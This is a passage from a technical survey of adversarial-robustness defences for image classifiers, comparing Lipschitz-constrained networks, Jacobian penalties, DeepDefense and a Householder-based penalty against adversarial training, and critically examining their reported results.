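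$$\|J(x)\|_{2\to2} \le \|W_L\|_{2\to2}\,\|W_{L-1}\|_{2\to2} \cdots \|W_1\|_{2\to2} .$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $x$, so it also bounds $\Lambda$, but it is usually far too large. Kumano and colleagues show this for their wide random networks, where a square weight matrix has norm $2\sigma_w$. At $\omega = 1$ that norm is 2.83, while the length of a Jacobian row stays close to 1 at any depth. Over ten layers, the product overstates the network's sensitivity by a factor of about 33,000. If the true distance to the boundary is 1, the certificate is at most about 0.00003.

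The overestimate has two sources. First, the product leaves out the masks, which remove half the squared length of a typical vector at each layer. This inflates the estimate by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer, or 32 over ten layers. Second, the product is calculated as if each layer's output pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In a random network these directions are unrelated, so the estimate grows by a further factor of 2 per layer, or 1,024 over ten.

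The same factor of $(2\sqrt2)^L$ appears in Geuchen and colleagues' bound on the expected Lipschitz constant of a random network. The actual constant of very wide networks without biases grows far more slowly with depth, so the product is a poor estimate of a network's sensitivity even at its most sensitive input.

### Networks built to have a constant of 1

If every weight matrix is orthogonal, misalignment no longer contributes to the gap, because an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector and so stretches no direction more than another. The ReLU masks can still leave a gap. With random masks, ten such layers would shrink a typical vector by a factor of 32, while the bound would stay at 1.

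Some designs therefore replace the ReLU with an activation based on the absolute value. Its slope is 1 or $-1$, so the diagonal matrix that replaces the mask has no zeros on its diagonal, and the network remains piecewise linear. If the last weight matrix has orthonormal rows and the others are square and orthogonal, the rows of $J(x)$ are orthonormal at every input. The difference between any two rows then has length $\sqrt2$, so the certificate equals the distance that the affine formula predicts. The true distance can still be larger, because the gradient may change direction after the input leaves its linear region.

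Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is the main cost. An ordinary gradient step $X - \eta G$ destroys orthogonality, and earlier methods rebuilt an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at every step, for example with a matrix inverse. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead multiply the current matrix by a small rotation:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X \exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A .$$

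The exponential of such a matrix $A$ is always orthogonal. Since the learning rate of a large network is around 0.001, $A$ is small, and a few terms of the series $I + A + \tfrac12 A^2 + \dots$ are usually enough to approximate the exponential. An update then needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Truncating the series leaves small errors, which the method removes once per pass through the data by resetting all the singular values to 1.

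Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped round at its edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly negates its values. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some of the channels, and learns only the orthogonal matrices.

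This allowed them to train networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. Certified accuracy kept improving with size. On ImageNet it was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-constrained models at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, and the method also set records on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Smaller constrained networks can already be trained with limited extra time compared with unconstrained ones, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports for networks that label every pixel of an image.

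A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself make a classifier robust. Dividing the outputs of any ReLU network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same decision boundaries. The constraint becomes useful only when training also requires large margins. Under the constraint, the network can no longer get these margins by scaling up its outputs, so training has to move the decision boundaries away from the data.

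That is hard for networks so tightly constrained. Hu and colleagues note that earlier models often failed to fit even CIFAR-100 well. Johnson and Rim blame the layer-by-layer approach, because robustness requires only that the product of the layers have a small norm, and requiring a small norm for every layer rules out many networks that would be equally robust. The method also excludes standard transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

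### Penalising the whole Jacobian

A penalty on $J(x)$ avoids the product bound and leaves the individual layers free. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda\,\|J(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and the norm can be any of several. The Frobenius norm adds up all the squared entries, which penalises every direction. The spectral norm, the largest singular value, penalises only the direction that the matrix stretches most.

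Tsyganov and colleagues propose penalising the Jacobian's two-to-infinity norm, which is the $\ell_2$ length of its longest row. They write the Jacobian with one row per input value and one column per class, the transpose of $J(x)$ here, so the norm measures how far the most influential input value can move the scores. This is the relevant quantity for $\ell_1$ attacks, which can put the whole perturbation on one value, but they tested the penalty against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

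Writing out the Jacobian at every training step would be too expensive, so all these methods estimate its norm from products of the matrix with vectors. Each product costs about as much as a backward pass. For the longest row of a matrix $A$, the estimate uses the fact that the squared row lengths are the diagonal entries of $AA^\top$:

1. Draw a vector $X$ of random signs and compute $AA^\top X$.
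2. Multiply entry $i$ of the result by $X_i$. Its average over many draws is the squared length of row $i$, because the contributions of the other rows have random signs and cancel.
3. Average over the draws, pick the row with the largest estimate, and compute the length of that row exactly with one more product.

The result never exceeds the true norm, but it is too small whenever the method picks the wrong row. On random matrices with 5,000 rows, where the longest row had a squared length 10% above the next, the method needed about 400 products to be reliable. Tsyganov and colleagues used five in training, so the penalty probably often acted on a row that was not the longest.

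They trained a WideResNet, a common type of convolutional network, with each penalty. The results on Tiny-ImageNet, averaged over three runs, were:

| Penalty | Products per estimate | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% |
| Frobenius | 1 | 20.7% |
| Spectral | 3 | 20.0% |
| Infinity | 3 | 19.7% |
| Two-to-infinity | 5 | 23.4% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius norm penalty and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity norm penalty. The Frobenius and spectral penalties slightly lowered accuracy under FGSM, from 24.4% to 23.5% and 23.3% respectively, and both raised clean accuracy from 75.5% to 75.7%. Computing the two-to-infinity penalty at one training step in 50 added almost no training time and raised clean accuracy by up to one point.

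These gains are small, and the attacks were weak. PGD took only two steps, with a budget of $2/255$, a quarter of the usual size for CIFAR images. A stronger attack would probably lower all the figures. The nearly unchanged clean accuracy suggests that the penalties were light. The stronger spectral penalty that Roth and colleagues used matched adversarial training, so the small gains here are weak evidence against Jacobian penalties in general.

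A more basic problem is that the norm of the whole matrix includes score changes that cannot alter the predicted class. In the earlier two-class example with Jacobian rows $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, the spectral norm is 14.1, and it comes entirely from the first input, which raises both scores equally. Setting the first column to zero would reduce the norm to 1.4, but the difference between the rows would still be $(0, 2)$, so the boundary would be no further away. A penalty on row differences would avoid this problem because it ignores changes shared by both scores.

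All these penalties also act on the Jacobian only at the training inputs and do not directly restrict it in neighbouring regions. A network can therefore satisfy them with a small gradient at $x$ and a large one just beyond the nearest region boundary. This is a form of gradient masking, and tests with few attack steps are the least likely to expose it.

### A penalty on each layer's active units

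Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises the layers separately but takes the masks into account:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac1L \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_i \phi'\big(z_{\ell,i}\big)^2\, \|W_{\ell,i}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation and $W_{\ell,i}$ holds the incoming weights of unit $i$ in layer $\ell$. For the ReLU, the squared slope is 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones, so the inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of $D_\ell W_\ell$. Each layer needs only numbers from the forward pass, which makes the penalty much cheaper than one on the full Jacobian.

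In a ReLU network, changing a weight slightly does not change the mask, so DREG acts as weight decay, shrinking each unit's incoming weights in proportion to how often the unit is active. It corrects for the masks but not for misalignment between layers. In a random layer of 1,000 units with $\omega = 1$, the masked matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 32, although the layer preserves the length of a typical vector.

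Martnishn ran 960 experiments on small networks with two or three hidden layers, using five random seeds for each combination of four activations, six regularisation settings and eight datasets. Average accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.55% with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and 76.27% with no regularisation. DREG's advantage over no regularisation was statistically significant, but its advantage over dropout was not. With ReLU units, DREG was the best method on two of the eight datasets.

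The only disturbances in the experiments were wrong training labels and random noise on heart recordings. No experiment included an adversarial attack, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations. Tolerance of random noise is little evidence of robustness to aligned perturbations, so DREG's value as a defence is unknown.

### Aligning the gradient with the features

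Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, limit the gradient's direction instead of its size. At each chosen layer, their penalty is

$$\beta_\ell\left(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_{h_\ell}\mathcal{L},\, h_\ell\big)\right),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the layer's vector of features and $\beta_\ell$ sets the strength. Because it depends only on an angle, rescaling the gradient cannot satisfy it. If the loss gradient is parallel to the image, a perturbation perpendicular to the image has no first-order effect on the loss, and the attacker has to brighten or darken the whole picture. Training needs an extra backward pass and then has to differentiate through the gradients, so it costs a few times as much as ordinary training.

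The idea resembles the normal alignment that Walker and colleagues study, but normal alignment applies to every row of the Jacobian, while DeepDefense constrains only the loss gradient, a single weighted sum of the rows. The difference between two rows, which gives the direction towards one rival class, can still point elsewhere.

The tests on CIFAR-10 fit this concern. They include Auto-PGD and a targeted form of it that aims at one rival class at a time. Each figure is an average over five trained networks:

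| Attack | Undefended | PGD training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4% | 53.2% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| Auto-PGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| Square Attack | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |

DeepDefense appears three times as robust as PGD training under ordinary PGD, but it is less robust under the targeted attack. Its accuracy falls from 74.6% to 19.4% between the two attacks. Both use gradients, so the fall strongly suggests that ordinary PGD was following a misleading gradient and that 74.6% is not a sound estimate of robust accuracy. The network still does better than an undefended one, so the penalty may provide some real protection.

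Other figures cast doubt on the evaluation. Lin and colleagues report about 86% accuracy under AutoAttack for the undefended network. AutoAttack includes targeted Auto-PGD, which on its own reduced that network's accuracy to zero, so the 86% must come from a fault in the test. The PGD-trained network also did much better under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, which suggests the attacks had different budgets or settings. Comparisons within a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows, and PGD training does better in the most damaging row.

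The alignment does not carry over well to new images either. In the first layer, the average cosine was about 0.94 on training images but 0.54 on test images. At a cosine of 0.54, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the image still has 84% of the gradient's length, so an attacker can avoid changing the brightness without weakening the attack much.

### Reading directions from the activation states

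Johnson and Rim avoid derivatives with respect to the input altogether. Their low-rank Householder expansion starts from the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12(z + |z|)$. Taking absolute values preserves the length of $z$, so a single reflection can turn $z$ into $|z|$:

$$|z| = (I - 2vv^\top)\,z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^\top)\,z ,$$

where $v$ is the unit vector along the negative entries of $z$. This is the substitution, described earlier, that splits the network into the unmasked product of the weights and a low-rank term. The rows of that term are combinations of the vectors $W_1^\top \cdots W_\ell^\top v_\ell$, one for each hidden layer.

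When two or more units in a layer are inactive, the resulting matrix is generally not the Jacobian, because a mask removes one dimension for each inactive unit, while $I - vv^\top$ removes only one. In the earlier example with three hidden units, all three are inactive at $(-1, -1.5)$, so the Jacobian is zero. In the version without an added constant, the expansion correctly gives an output of 0 there, but its matrix is $(0.32, -0.21)$, so it wrongly predicts that small input changes can alter the output.

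The expansion's directions thus need not be the ones an attacker would choose. Johnson and Rim tested whether these directions matter, using a convolutional network for MNIST whose expansion has seven directions in a 784-dimensional space. Moving the images along one direction at a time, by up to 30% of their length, changed 7.79% of the network's answers, compared with 1.88% for random directions. AutoAttack changed 28.01% with perturbations a third as long.

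The projection test described earlier gives better support, since removing the seven directions from AutoAttack's perturbations weakened them far more than removing seven random ones did. But random directions are a weak baseline, because removing seven of them takes away, on average, less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length. Removing seven directions found another way, such as the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian, would show whether the Householder directions are special or just one way of finding sensitive inputs.

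For training, the method uses the matching directions in the outputs. In a network without biases, these are

$$\phi_\ell = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_{\ell+1}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell) - z_\ell\big) .$$

The bracket is the correction that the ReLU makes in layer $\ell$, and the weight matrices map it to the scores without any further masks. The penalty adds each $\phi_\ell$, multiplied by a random number between $-1$ and 1, to the scores and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The penalty therefore depends on the size of $\phi_\ell$ relative to the gaps between the scores. In the examples shown, training reduced the size of these vectors by a factor of about 100.

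An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 12.7 seconds. That corresponds to adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps, and is 8.7 times faster than training with 40. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the $\ell_2$ budget as a fraction of each image's length:

| Relative budget | Undefended | Householder penalty | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
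| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim conclude that the penalty matches 40-step adversarial training up to a relative budget of 0.012 and 3-step adversarial training up to 0.02. At 0.012, however, the attack hardly works on any of the networks. Even the undefended one classifies 99.10% of images correctly, and the three defended ones differ by at most four images in 10,000. The match at that budget is therefore weak evidence that the penalty defends as well as adversarial training.

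The larger budgets are more informative. At 0.1, the penalty removes well over half of the errors that the attack causes in the undefended network, but 3-step PGD training does better and takes only about 5% longer. The gap is wider under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.1, where accuracy is 70.05% with the penalty and 86.47% with 3-step training, although none of the networks was trained against that norm. These results show that training can make a network more robust without using input derivatives, but they do not yet show that avoiding them is worthwhile.

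### Comparison with adversarial training

The 2025 tests include no such direct comparison for penalties on the whole Jacobian, but Pan's figures for PGD training, given earlier, allow a rough one. PGD training kept about 27% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 20% on Tiny-ImageNet under AutoAttack, while the two-to-infinity penalty kept 14.5% and 23.4% under a far weaker attack with a quarter of the budget. The networks differ, and the penalty preserved clean accuracy, which adversarial training often lowers. Even so, these results are not evidence that a light Jacobian penalty can replace adversarial training at standard budgets.

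Lipschitz-constrained networks are harder to compare with adversarially trained ones, because they can certify that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction. Brau and colleagues point out that PGD only approximates the worst perturbation during training, so a stronger attack could still succeed later. An adversarially trained network also has a Lipschitz constant, but bounding it by multiplying the layer norms would usually give a certified radius too small to be useful.

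The two approaches also tend to use different budgets. An $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $r$ guarantees the answer only against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size up to $r/\sqrt d$. For a 224-by-224 colour image with pixels from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 protects against changes of up to about $0.7/255$ per pixel, while attacks on ImageNet classifiers often use $4/255$. On CIFAR-10, covering the standard budget of $8/255$ would require an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius 1.74.
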